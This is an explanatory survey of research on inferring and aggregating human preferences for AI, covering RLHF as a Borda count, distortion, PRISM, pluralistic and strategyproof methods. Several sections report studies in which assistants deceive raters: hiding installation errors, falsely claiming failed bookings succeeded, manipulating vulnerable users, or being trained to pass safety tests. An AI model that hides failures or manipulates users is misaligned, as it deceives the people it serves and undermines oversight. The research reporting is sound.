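Learning from people's comparisons still requires a model of how people make them. Developers who ask people to compare short clips of behaviour usually assume that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. Knox and colleagues give an example where this assumption seems wrong. In one clip, a car speeds towards a brick wall but hasn't yet hit it. In the other, a car that was about to crash escapes with a scrape. Only the second car is damaged, but most people would probably prefer that clip.

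Knox and colleagues propose that people judge regret, which is how much worse the behaviour was than the best available. If nothing happens by chance, then

regret = value of the starting position − (rewards during the clip + value of the final position)

Here the value of a position is the total future reward from the best possible driving. Suppose a crash has a reward of −100 and a scrape has a reward of −5. The first car starts in a position with value 0, receives a reward of 0 during the clip and ends in a position with value −100, so its regret is 100. The second car starts in a position with value −5, because even the best driving would lead to a scrape. It receives −5 for the scrape and ends safely in a position with value 0, so its regret is 0.

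The difference also affects what a system can learn about risk. Suppose a bet wins £11 or loses £10 with equal probability. It makes money on average, but would lose money on average if the prize were £9. With either prize, someone who always prefers the better outcome ranks winning above not betting, and not betting above losing, so her rankings don't show whether she should bet. Someone who judges the decision itself prefers to bet when the prize is £11 but not when it is £9.

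Knox and colleagues taught participants a game in which a van earns $50 for reaching its destination and loses $50 for hitting a sheep. After excluding people who had misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 comparisons between pairs of clips from 50 participants. Among pairs with the same difference in total reward, people still tended to prefer the clip in which the van's position improved more. The regret model predicted their choices better, and the policies trained with it performed better.

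This evidence is unusually direct because the researchers knew the true rewards and tested real people. But the regret model assumes that people can recognise good decisions. That assumption is reasonable when the task is avoiding sheep, but less so when a traveller has to judge an itinerary for a city she has never visited.

### Whether a good predictor knows what people want

A more ambitious approach is to train one model on a large part of experimental psychology. Binz and colleagues did this in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025). They trained a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's language model Llama on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 experiments. The resulting model, Centaur, predicted the choices of new participants better than psychologists' specialised models in nearly every experiment. It also predicted choices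 well when the researchers changed the story around a task, for example by replacing spaceships with magic carpets.

Critics doubt that Centaur works the way people do. Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, report that Centaur could recall 256 digits in a memory test, while most people recall about seven. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, replaced the instructions for some tasks with an order to choose a particular option every time, but Centaur often still predicted the original participants' answers. It may rely partly on patterns in a participant's earlier choices, which it receives as input before predicting the next one.

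A better version of Centaur might overcome these objections and still not reveal what people want. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer can already predict everything a person will do, so even a perfect Centaur would leave their problem unsolved. Evans and colleagues mention someone who smokes every day and wishes she could stop. A model could correctly predict every cigarette she smokes without revealing that wish, and an assistant that acted on those predictions would keep supplying her with cigarettes.

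Centaur could still help researchers to improve B. In many psychology experiments participants earn points, so researchers know roughly what participants are trying to achieve and can study how they fall short. Binz and colleagues used Centaur to look for choices that it predicted correctly and a simpler theory got wrong, then revised the theory. The revised theory can be a better account of B because a person has supplied the missing assumption that participants want points. However, this doesn't establish that people choose a home in the same way as they choose between coloured shapes for points.

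### Raters who see only part of the work

People who rate AI systems often see only a summary of the work. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when raters judge what they believe the system did. In one example, an assistant installs software and hides the error messages, so the user sees a clean log and assumes that nothing went wrong.

Suppose a travel assistant's bookings succeed half the time. A successful booking is worth 10 to the traveller and a failed one is worth 0. If the assistant reports every error to her, her ratings average 5. If it hides the errors, she always sees a clean record. She believes a clean record means success 90% of the time, so she rates each booking 9. Training on her ratings therefore rewards the assistant for hiding errors, although just as many bookings fail.

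Lang and colleagues proved that if training on such ratings produces a policy that is worse for the person than the best one, that policy makes its work look better than it is, spends too much effort showing the rater how well it has done, or both. An assistant with the second fault might send the traveller six confirmations of a booking when she would rather it had spent the time finding a better hotel.

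If B accurately describes what the traveller concluded from what she saw, the system that learns from the ratings can treat her 9 as a judgment about a clean record, not as evidence that the booking succeeded. Lang and colleagues showed that this is sometimes enough to recover what she wants, but that in other cases ambiguity remains. Lang and Forré (2025) have since proposed using large AI models to help represent what raters believe, so that designers don't have to specify those beliefs exactly.

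### Preferences that the system changes

So far, p has stayed the same, but an assistant that talks to someone every day may change what she wants. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, argue that methods that assume fixed preferences can reward a system for changing them. If the traveller's assistant persuades her to enjoy whatever is easiest to book, her ratings will rise.

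It isn't obvious what the assistant should aim for instead. Counting only the preferences she started with gives it no reason to help her discover that she likes opera, but counting only the ones she ends up with gives it a reason to make her easy to please. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible standards and found that each either allowed influence people wouldn't want or was too cautious to be useful.

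To identify manipulation, Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that a machine overrides a person's preferences if it puts her in a situation where she acts badly by her own standards. An advertiser who pressures her into buying something she doesn't want would meet this definition. But because the definition has no neutral starting point, a machine that simply failed to make her more rational would also meet it. They acknowledge that it doesn't yet capture ideas such as mental integrity or self-determination.

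Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on approval from simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. Some chatbots learned to manipulate or lie to users. A booking assistant, for example, learned to tell users that it had made a reservation when the booking system had failed. Even when only 2% of users were easy to manipulate, the chatbots could learn to identify them and treat everyone else properly, so a developer who tests a chatbot on a few typical users might miss the problem. Using another language model to filter out bad examples sometimes helped, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The simulated users were language models, so the experiment doesn't show how often real people would fall for the same tactics.

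To target the vulnerable 2%, a chatbot has to detect how different people respond, which is part of B. Critch and Krueger warn that a detailed model of human thinking is useful for manipulation as well as for assistance. They note that social media companies already use models of their users to design addictive features. Similarly, an assistant that can predict where the traveller will stop reading can put the cancellation fee at the top of the page or just below that point.

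Critch and Krueger also see a reason to keep some models of human thinking private. An independent safety tester could use one to simulate how people would respond to a new system, but a developer with access to the same model could train the system to pass the test. Binz and colleagues released Centaur and its training data publicly. This let critics find its weaknesses, but it also means a safety tester couldn't use Centaur for a test that developers hadn't seen.

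## What happens when one reward model is trained on many people's judgments

A developer who uses RLHF usually pools comparisons from many people and fits one set of scores to all of them. The reward model's inputs are the prompt and the answer, and don't include who made each judgment. If the judges want different things, the fitted scores still put the answers in a single order, so the fitting settles the disagreement by some rule. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that under certain conditions this rule is the Borda count. Developers use the Bradley–Terry model to allow for noise in people's choices, and few are likely to have intended the voting rule that results from it.

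Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgment but is not an input to the reward model. The obvious example is the judge's identity, but the instructions she received, the day of the week and her mistakes can also be hidden context. The theorem therefore covers some of the factors that make even one person's preferences hard to infer.

### How fitting scores becomes a vote

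The theorem's main conditions are that the developer has unlimited comparisons, draws every pair of options equally often, and lets the reward model give each option any score. Under these conditions, one option scores higher than another exactly when it has a higher Borda count, which is an option's average chance of being preferred to another option.

The reason lies in the loss function. Leaving aside a small penalty on large scores, the loss is lowest when each option's predicted wins add up to its actual wins:

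Σ σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ P(a beats b)

Both sums run over all the rivals b. The left side grows with r(a), so an option with more total wins must have a higher score. The fit must match these totals but can be wrong about any particular pair.

Suppose a chatbot can suggest three itineraries for a week in Lisbon. A fills every day with sights, B mixes sights with the beach, and C is all beach. Of the judges, 60% rank them A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. If the developer compares all the pairs equally often, the win rates are:

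| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 1.2 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 1.4 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.4 |

A beats each rival by 60 to 40, so it wins under majority rule, but B wins the most comparisons in total. With C's score set at 0, the best-fitting scores are about 1.24 for A and 1.55 for B. The fitted model therefore predicts that people will prefer B to A 58% of the time, although 60% of them chose A.

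Training then magnifies the small gap between the scores of A and B. If the starting model suggests A and B equally often, and the penalty for moving away from it has a weight of 0.1, the trained policy suggests B about 21 times as often as A. Removing C, which nobody ranked first, reverses the result. Only the 60–40 comparison remains, so A scores higher and the policy suggests it about 58 times as often as B.

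The ranking also depends on how often each pair is compared. In this example, A also comes first if the developer compares A with B more than twice as often as each of the other pairs. In practice, a language model writes the candidate answers, so the kinds of answers it tends to produce help determine which pairs people judge. Direct preference optimisation skips the reward model but is affected in the same way, because under the same assumptions it produces the same policy.

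### Whether B is a fair compromise

There is a good case for B. It is nobody's last choice, whereas 40% of the judges put A last. Whether it is better on average depends on how much the sightseers would mind a few days on the beach. Put everyone on a scale from 0 for their worst option to 1 for their best, setting aside the doubts about such scales, and let *m* be what B is worth to the sightseers. Then

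average for A = 0.6

average for B = 0.4 + 0.6*m*

B is better whenever *m* is above one third. The Borda count in effect assumes that *m* is one half, because it treats every step in a person's ranking as equal. If the sightseers would enjoy B almost as much as A, this assumption understates B's value. But if *m* is only 0.1, A averages 0.6, B averages 0.46 and C averages at most 0.4. The majority then prefers the option with the higher average in every pair, but the reward model still puts B first.

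Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that such cases exist. They also proved more generally that when the comparisons show only which option each judge prefers, and not how the judges differ, no deterministic method can always rank the options by average utility, however many comparisons it has.

They also show that the learned order normally matches average utility if the hidden context acts like random noise, independent and with the same distribution for every option. Pooling should therefore work tolerably well when judges differ mostly by accident, as they might over which of two summaries is clearer. It is riskier when a particular answer matters enormously to a few people.

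Their example is a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a federal aid programme for students from low-income families. Suppose these users are 80% of the total, and reading about the grant lowers each one's utility by 1 but raises each other user's by 50. Including the information raises average utility by 9.2, but 80% of the comparisons favour leaving it out, so training removes it. With only two options, the Borda count and majority rule agree, and both ignore the size of the benefit.

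Siththaranjan and colleagues are cautious about replacing the Borda count with an average of people's utilities. When utilities are roughly normally distributed, the Borda count gives extreme ones less weight than an average would. This hurts the poorer students, but it might also stop a few fanatics from dictating what a chatbot says.

So B is often a defensible choice, and a group that knew about the rule might well adopt it. A result that depends on whether someone happened to include C is harder to defend. A committee using the Borda count would at least know that its shortlist mattered, but a developer sampling answers from a language model may not realise that those answers are a shortlist.

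### An answer that everyone likes less

The third condition, that the reward model can give any option any score, rarely holds exactly. A reward model has to score answers that nobody has judged, so it relies on their features. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies models whose score is a weighted sum of fixed features, and tests them against two axioms, or basic requirements, from social choice theory. Pareto optimality, also one of Arrow's conditions, requires that if everyone prefers one answer to another, the model ranks it higher. Pairwise majority consistency requires the model to produce the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if such a ranking exists and the model can produce it.

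The Borda count satisfies the first axiom but not the second, as the Lisbon example shows. When the score must be a weighted sum, Bradley–Terry fitting can violate both axioms, even with everyone's complete rankings. Fitting with a broad family of similar loss functions can also violate both.

The proof uses six options, which can be illustrated as holidays that differ in liveliness and comfort. A resort has 2 units of liveliness and 1 of comfort, a town has 1 of each, and a cabin has 0 of each. The other three options are near copies of these, each very slightly less lively than its original, and the cabin's copy is also very slightly more comfortable. Of the judges, 60% like liveliness and like comfort twice as much. The other 40% dislike liveliness and don't care about comfort.

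The first group prefers the copy of the cabin to the original because it is more comfortable, and the second group prefers it because it is quieter. But most of the comparisons are between resorts, towns and cabins, and the model can fit those as well as possible by putting a positive weight on liveliness alone, so it gives comfort almost no weight. Because the copy is slightly less lively, the model scores it below the original, even though every judge prefers it.

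It is hard to tell how often this happens in real systems. The differences that cause it are tiny, and developers normally adjust the features during training instead of holding them fixed. Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical, but they do show that a reward model does not always learn an order that all the judges agree on.

They also describe a rule that satisfies both axioms. It scores each option by the number of rivals it beats by a majority, then fills the ranking from the top, choosing for each position the highest-scoring option that a weighted sum can put there without reversing a unanimous preference. In the Lisbon example, it would put A first if the features allowed it. The rule needs an explicit ban on reversing unanimous preferences because, as Ge and colleagues proved, any rule of this kind that relies only on majority verdicts must sometimes override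 one.

Researchers have since tried to make such repairs practical. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) proposes an algorithm that violates the two axioms less often than Bradley–Terry fitting, on both artificial and real preference data. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) describes a 2025 result that reweighting the Bradley–Terry loss can keep near-duplicate answers from changing the outcome. This would help because sampled answers often include near-duplicates, but it would not remove the influence of an option as distinct as C.

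### How much average utility can be lost

When a method breaks an axiom, people might lose very little utility. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure the loss directly in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best average utility any policy could achieve to the average utility of the policy the method produces. A distortion of 1 would be perfect, while a distortion of 5 means that people could end up with a fifth of the average utility that was possible.

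In their model, each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and each person chooses according to her own Bradley–Terry model, with β measuring how reliably she picks what she prefers. If β is 10, she chooses the better of two answers 73% of the time when they differ by 0.1, and almost always when they differ by 1. Gölz and colleagues proved that if each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

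(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

when there are many options. For β = 10 this comes to 5.

The loss is unavoidable because very different populations can produce the same votes. Suppose 4.8% of people get a utility of 1 from one particular answer and 0 from any other, while everyone else gets 0 from that answer and 0.01 from any other. The first group nearly always chooses the special answer. The rest choose against it only 52.5% of the time, since they hardly care. Every comparison then splits 50–50, so the data can't distinguish the special answer from the others, even though its average utility is five times as high.

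If there is no limit on how far the policy can move from the starting model, Nash learning from human feedback achieves this minimum distortion, and standard RLHF does worse. When β is large, RLHF's distortion is at least roughly β, about twice the minimum. It is never more than the square of the minimum (25 for β = 10).

The gap becomes much larger when the policy has to stay close to the starting model, as it does in practice. Suppose there are three answers, P, Q and R. One person in 5,000 gets 1 from Q and nothing from the others. Everyone else gets 1 from R, 0.1 from P and nothing from Q. With β at 10, Q beats R in about 2.5 comparisons out of 10,000, while P beats R in only 2.2, because a few people strongly prefer Q. If the judges compare P and Q almost exclusively with R, the reward model will score Q above P.

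This does no harm if the policy can learn to give R. But if the starting model almost never writes R, and the limit on drifting from that model keeps R rare, the choice is effectively between P and Q. RLHF chooses Q, worth 0.0002 on average, over P, worth 0.1. Gölz and colleagues proved that RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β in cases like this, and that it has no upper bound under some ways of selecting the pairs. Nash learning keeps its original guarantee because it compares a policy only with other policies under the same limit.

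These are worst cases, and the one with P, Q and R needs a training set very unlike what the starting model writes. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the training set matches the model's writing. Still, the results are a good reason to prefer Nash learning where a developer expects real disagreement, and to check that the answers people compare resemble the ones the policy can give. The choice of comparisons is also a concern for Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to users' votes, because it shows new and highly ranked models more often.

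### How far people disagree about chatbots

This would matter little if people mostly wanted the same answers. To find out whether they do, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. The participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models in late 2023. They opened each conversation with a message of their own, rated up to four models' replies on a sliding scale, and continued with the one they liked best.

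No model came close to pleasing everyone. Among participants chosen to represent the US population, even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being chosen over three random rivals, compared with 25% if participants had picked at random. Rankings also varied by region. Compared with their overall ranks, one of Meta's Llama models was seven places lower among participants in Asia, and a Mistral model was seven places higher among those in Africa.

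The 45% overstates disagreement about values. Participants asked different questions, and a model may answer one well and another poorly. Kirk and colleagues also encouraged them to discuss their values and controversial subjects, where people are most likely to disagree. However, the researchers found that preferences still differed within groups of people who had asked practically the same thing, such as whether God exists.

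PRISM also shows that it matters who judges. Kirk and colleagues simulated panels that each picked one model for everybody. Panels of 100 American men generally chose models that suited the whole US sample less well than the models chosen by representative panels of 100 drawn from that sample. Panels of 100 white Americans left non-white participants worse off than representative panels did, but a developer who looked only at the average would have preferred the white panels, because their choices were slightly better for the sample as a whole.

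Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), most of them at Meta, ran a more controlled study for *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. They surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, on topics such as travel and writing, and chose among four replies to each. Three of the replies were written to differ in values. For example, one might be more traditional, one more secular and one in between. In every country the average participant was near the middle, but many leaned in each direction.

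Language models varied much less than the participants. When 21 models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their replies leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and only 41% of the participants' scores fell within the models' range. Zhang and colleagues designed the survey's replies to be far apart, so the results show that people differ when they have a real choice, but are weaker evidence of how often people would object to an ordinary chatbot's answer.

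The models' uniformity limits which preferences RLHF can learn. Zhang and colleagues imagine a user who writes that she is struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith and others a secular one, but if the model writes four secular replies, people's choices among them can't reveal this difference. In the researchers' tests, a set of four sampled replies contained a traditional one only 15% of the time on average, and one that emphasised economic and physical security only 30%.

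Asking a single model to write four replies at once that "represent diverse values" raised those figures to 60% and 53%. Zhang and colleagues then trained models towards each set of values, using an AI judge to supply the preferences. Models trained on the more varied replies beat the original about 70–90% of the time, while those trained on ordinary samples won little more often than chance, even when the samples came from 21 different models. The same AI judge scored the results, so they are evidence of what training can pick up from the candidate replies, but not of whether users were happier.

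Zhang and colleagues used the same technique to build Community Alignment, a public collection of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the five countries. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can separate disagreement between people from differences between questions, which PRISM's design mostly does not allow. The median participant made 67 comparisons, against 19 in PRISM, which provides more data for modeling individuals.

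### Modelling the disagreement

One remedy is to have the reward model estimate a spread of scores for each answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues call this distributional preference learning. In the simpler version, the model gives each answer a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and predicts that a beats b with probability

Φ( (μ_a − μ_b) / √(s_a² + s_b²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A wide spread suggests that something missing from the model's inputs affects how people judge the answer.

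The researchers tested the idea on a public dataset from Anthropic in which some judges had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. They withheld which instruction applied to each comparison. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture preferred a harmful answer to a safe one on 25% of "jailbreak" prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. A second type of distributional model, which spreads probability over a list of possible scores, did worse, at 32%, when answers were ranked by their average score. Ranking them by the bottom 1% of their estimated scores instead cut the rate to 13%. Accuracy at identifying the more helpful answer to harmless prompts fell only from 68% to 66%.

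That is a useful gain, but Siththaranjan and colleagues measured which answers the reward model scored higher and did not train a chatbot with it. In their experiment, the hidden context was an instruction, and the cautious choice was clearly right. When people have different tastes, ranking answers by their lowest plausible score could produce a chatbot that avoids anything a minority dislikes. A wide spread of scores also doesn't show who prefers which answer.

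In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) tried to identify the groups of judges who disagree. They first proved that a policy trained on one pooled reward must fall short of what suits a group, and that the shortfall grows as the group's preferences become more distinctive and shrinks as its share of the data rises. In an experiment with film reviews, most judges wanted positive sentiment and a minority wanted brevity. Standard RLHF produced very positive text and ignored length.

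Chakraborty and colleagues' method assigns people to groups, fits a reward model to each group, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing. It then trains the policy to maximise the reward of whichever group is doing worst. They report that it outperformed existing methods on language models with up to 7 billion parameters. In the Lisbon example, it would choose B as long as the sightseers got anything from B, because A gives the other group nothing and C gives the sightseers nothing.

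Here the aggregation rule is at least explicit, so people can argue with it. They may well object that a group's size makes no difference once the method has identified the group. If only 1% of judges ranked B, C, A, the policy would still suggest B to everyone, even if the sightseers barely liked it. Like any rule that protects the worst-off, this rule also needs rewards that are comparable between groups.

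### Giving each person a different answer

A developer may not need to combine preferences if each user can have their own answer. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) give the reward model a variable that represents the kind of person judging. A network estimates this variable from a few of the person's comparisons, and the reward model then scores answers for someone like them. Training requires several comparisons from each person and a record of which came from the same person, but no information about age, income or background.

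One person would tire before making enough comparisons to train a reward model from scratch, but here she only has to show which of the patterns found in other people's choices fits her. In the Lisbon example, one comparison between A and C would be enough to give every user their first choice, the sightseeing tour for those who pick A and the mixed week for those who pick C. Poddar and colleagues report that their reward models outperformed existing approaches by 10–25% on language datasets with conflicting preferences. Their method also estimates the uncertainty in its predictions about a user, so it can select the questions that would reveal most about her.

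Real users will fit the patterns less neatly. Someone whose tastes differ from those of everyone in the training data may get answers meant for a person she resembles only superficially. Some answers also affect people other than the user, and Kirk and colleagues point out that one person's preferences about a chatbot may conflict with other people's interests.

Personalisation does not help when a single action applies to everyone. Suppose the 100 judges are colleagues travelling to Lisbon together, with one coach and one itinerary. Even if the assistant correctly predicts that 60 of them rank the possible itineraries A, B, C and 40 rank them B, C, A, it can book only one. Majority rule selects A and the Borda count selects B. Poddar and colleagues say they aim only to represent people's differences accurately, not to reconcile them.

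Accurate personal models would still improve the decision, but their scores can't simply be added together, because comparisons don't determine the scale of each person's scores. Poddar and colleagues found that large differences in scale interfered with training, so they used a method that keeps the scores within bounds. An employer who added those scores would be giving each colleague a weight that the researchers had chosen to make the training work.

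## How differing beliefs, strategic reports and private information affect a shared assistant

Even if the colleagues travelling to Lisbon have agreed how much each person's preferences should count, their shared assistant still has other problems to handle. Some colleagues may want the beach only because they expect sunshine, while others expect rain. Anyone who understands how the assistant combines their answers may gain by exaggerating. Colleagues may also tell the assistant things, such as a medical condition, that they don't want the others to know.

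### Betting on the colour of a cake

Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, imagine that Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Neither cares what colour it is, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each of them gets 20. Suppose they tell it instead, before anyone has seen the cake, to give all of it to whoever is right about the colour. Each then expects

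0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27

In terms of cake, each expects 0.9 of it instead of 0.5, so both prefer the bet.

A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy would be better for one person without being worse for another. Always halving the cake is not Pareto-optimal here, because Alice and Bob, each judging by their own beliefs, both expect more from the bet. But a robot that maximises a weighted sum of their utilities, with fixed weights, can't carry out the bet. With equal weights, halving the cake scores 20 and giving it all to one person scores 15, whatever its colour, so the robot always halves it. If Alice's weight is above two thirds, she always gets the whole cake. Critch and Russell proved that no choice of fixed weights results in both people expecting a utility of 27.

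To find a rule that works, they consider the whole policy before anyone has seen the cake. The robot can choose between policies by lottery, and it follows that every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum of the two people's expectations:

w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂]

E₁ is an average that uses Alice's probabilities, and E₂ uses Bob's. Each expectation can be broken down by what the robot might observe, *o*:

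Σ ( w₁P₁(o) E₁[U₁ | o] + w₂P₂(o) E₂[U₂ | o] )

The sum covers every possible observation, and the robot can act differently after each one, so it does best by maximising the bracketed expression separately for each *o*. That expression multiplies each person's weight by the probability they gave in advance to what the robot saw. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, her weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and his becomes 0.05. Giving her the whole cake then scores 13.5 and halving it scores 10, so the robot gives it all to her.

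With more observations, these factors multiply. Suppose the traveller thinks each day of a family holiday has a 60% chance of sunshine, her husband thinks 40%, and both regard the days as independent. After ten sunny days, her weight is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, times his. A scientist updates her confidence in two theories in a similar way, but here the weights also determine how much each person's interests count.

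If two people have the same beliefs, the probabilities are equal and cancel out, leaving the fixed weights of Harsanyi's theorem. The theorem therefore applies only when everyone agrees about the facts, and people who share an assistant often disagree about them.

### Whether the loser would still agree

If the cake turns out to be red, Bob gets nothing, and he would gain 20 by persuading the robot to halve it. He knew the terms, so he can hardly say that Alice tricked him, but Critch and Russell acknowledge that such a contract works only if people remain willing to uphold it after its bets are settled. Their model also leaves out the control that people usually keep over a system after building it.

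There is also reason to doubt that the bet was a good idea. Between them, Alice and Bob expected 1.8 cakes from a single cake. If their utilities are comparable, halving the cake gives them a total utility of 40, while the bet gives them 30 whatever the colour. The philosopher Philippe Mongin called such agreement "spurious unanimity", because people endorse the same plan based on beliefs that can't all be right. Someone who thought the two colours equally likely would expect Alice and Bob to get 15 each from the bet, and advise them to cut the cake.

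Another difficulty is that, after ten sunny days of the holiday, the rule counts all the traveller's tastes 58 times as much as her husband's, even her taste in restaurants. A sensible family might just trust her weather forecasts more. Her husband might accept the rule's result if he had deliberately bet his influence on the weather, but few people would expect a shared assistant to treat an ordinary disagreement as a bet.

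Critch and Russell make the strong assumption that the two people know each other's beliefs and have finished revising their own. In 1976 Robert Aumann proved that two perfect reasoners who start from the same prior probabilities can't disagree once their estimates are common knowledge. Alice's confidence should therefore make Bob reconsider his own estimate, and an assistant could help a lot by asking them both what they know about the cake before it offers a bet.

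The rule is most attractive when people would otherwise refuse to share. Critch's main reason for the work was that two countries might race to build powerful AI systems because they couldn't agree on how to run a joint one. They may find it easier to sign an agreement that each expects to do well from than an even split. But once one side's predictions fail, it has good reason to leave, just as the other side gains influence over the system.

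### When it pays to misreport

Alice and Bob's robot knows what each of them wants, but a shared assistant usually has to ask people or watch them, and they may mislead it. A voting rule is strategyproof if nobody can get a result they prefer by misreporting their preferences, whatever the others do. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that if people can have any rankings, at least three options can win, and the rule always picks one winner without using chance, then the only strategyproof rule is a dictatorship, in which one fixed person's favourite always wins. In 1978 Gibbard extended the result to rules that use chance. To be strategyproof, such a rule must be a lottery over rules that each either put one person in charge or choose between only two fixed options.

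Suppose three colleagues use the Borda count to choose between a sightseeing week, a mixed week and a beach week, with 2 points for a first choice, 1 for a second and 0 for a last. Two of them rank the options in that order. The third puts the mixed week first and sightseeing last. Sightseeing and the mixed week tie with 4 points each. If one of the first two pretends to like the mixed week least, it drops to 3 points and sightseeing wins. RLHF on pooled comparisons can amount to a Borda count, so people who label data for a chatbot may have the same incentive to misreport their preferences.

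Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) show in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this problem remains even if a developer learns how much each person values each feature of the options and then chooses the option with the highest total value. Their example can be adapted to a couple choosing a holiday, where she cares only about sights and he cares only about the beach. A mixed week offers half a unit of each, while a city week offers three quarters of a unit of sights and no beach.

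| | Her value | His value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed week, if she is honest | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| City week, if she is honest | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Mixed week, if she claims to hate the beach | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| City week, if she claims to hate the beach | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |

She gets the city week by claiming to dislike the beach as much as she likes sights. Judged by her true preferences, she gets 0.75 instead of 0.5, and he gets nothing. In a slightly different example, the same lie also works against MaxMin-RLHF, which protects the worst-off group.

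Misreporting can do much more damage than this. Suppose everyone except one colleague loves hotel A, and she very slightly prefers hotel B, which has an enormous lobby. Nobody in the group cares about lobbies, but she tells the assistant that lobby size is all that matters to her. If the lobby is large enough, the assistant books hotel B. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, a single strategic person can make the chosen option almost worthless to the group as a whole.

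### What a guarantee of honesty costs

Kleine Buening and colleagues used the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to show that a training method that is always strategyproof must sometimes serve people very badly. With *k* people, its worst-case result is at most 1/*k* of the best achievable average utility. Suppose each of 100 colleagues has a favorite itinerary that is worth 1 to them and nothing to anyone else, and they all share a second choice worth 0.99 to each of them. Booking the shared second choice gives an average of 0.99. Letting one person dictate the choice gives an average of 0.01, because that person picks their own favorite. Choosing the dictator by lot would be fairer but would give the same average.

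Economists sometimes solve this problem with payments. Under the best-known scheme, each person pays an amount equal to the loss their participation causes the others, which makes honesty the best strategy. Several researchers have adapted such schemes to RLHF, but Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments impractical in many real applications. Charging for influence would also favour whichever of the people sharing the assistant could most easily afford it.

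Their own method depends on the median, which is hard to manipulate when people disagree along a single scale, such as the length of a trip. If the assistant books the average for the family whose members wanted to be away for three, five and ten nights, they go for six, but the person who wants ten can get ten by asking for 22. If it books the median, they go for five, and asking for 22 makes no difference.

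Kleine Buening and colleagues apply this idea to each feature separately. They estimate how much each person values sights, beaches and so on from that person's comparisons, then take the median value for each feature. Because the estimates are uncertain, they choose the policy that does best under the least favourable medians consistent with the data. If the estimates were perfect, nobody could gain by lying. With *n* comparisons from each person and *d* features, the possible gain is at most proportional to

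√(d/n)

leaving aside a factor for how well the comparisons cover the possible policies. Four times as many comparisons therefore halve the limit on what a liar can gain.

The policy's shortfall from the best average utility is roughly at most

√(d/k) + k√(d/n)

The first part falls as more people participate, but the second part rises with *k*. To keep the second part constant when the number of people doubles, the developer needs four times as many comparisons from each person, which is a lot to ask because people tire quickly.

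The method gets around the theorem by restricting what people can disagree about. It assumes that the assistant can vary each feature independently, so that more time at the beach never means less time for sights, although in a seven-day week it usually does. The proof also assumes that the median approaches the average as more people take part, which is reasonable if opinions are spread evenly around the average. That assumption fails in the earlier example of the college-application chatbot, where most users would slightly rather not read about a federal grant that matters enormously to a minority. The average benefit of mentioning the grant is positive, but the median is negative however many users the developer asks. A rule that limits the effect of exaggerated reports also tends to limit the influence of people who really do care that much.

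### Lies that the liar has to live with

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends the assistance game, in which a machine learns one person's goal by watching her, to a machine that serves several people. The machine tries to maximise a combination of their utilities, such as the sum, but each person tries to maximise her own, so she may do better by misleading the machine than by teaching it well. People are less likely to lie when they lose something by lying.

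In one version of the game, the people act first and the robot learns from watching them. Each person's total utility is

U = α × (value of her own actions) + (1 − α) × (value of the robot's later actions)

where α measures how much the first stage matters to her. If α is small enough, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies almost unchanged. If it is larger, the cost of acting against her own tastes can outweigh what she gains by misleading the robot.

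Suppose the traveller chooses four dinners for herself while the assistant watches, and the assistant then chooses dinners for the whole group. Her favourite kind of restaurant is worth 10 to her. If she pretends to prefer another kind, worth 7, each dinner the assistant later chooses will be worth 8 to her instead of 6. She loses 3 at each of her own four dinners and gains 2 at each later one, so pretending leaves her better off only if the assistant will choose more than six dinners.

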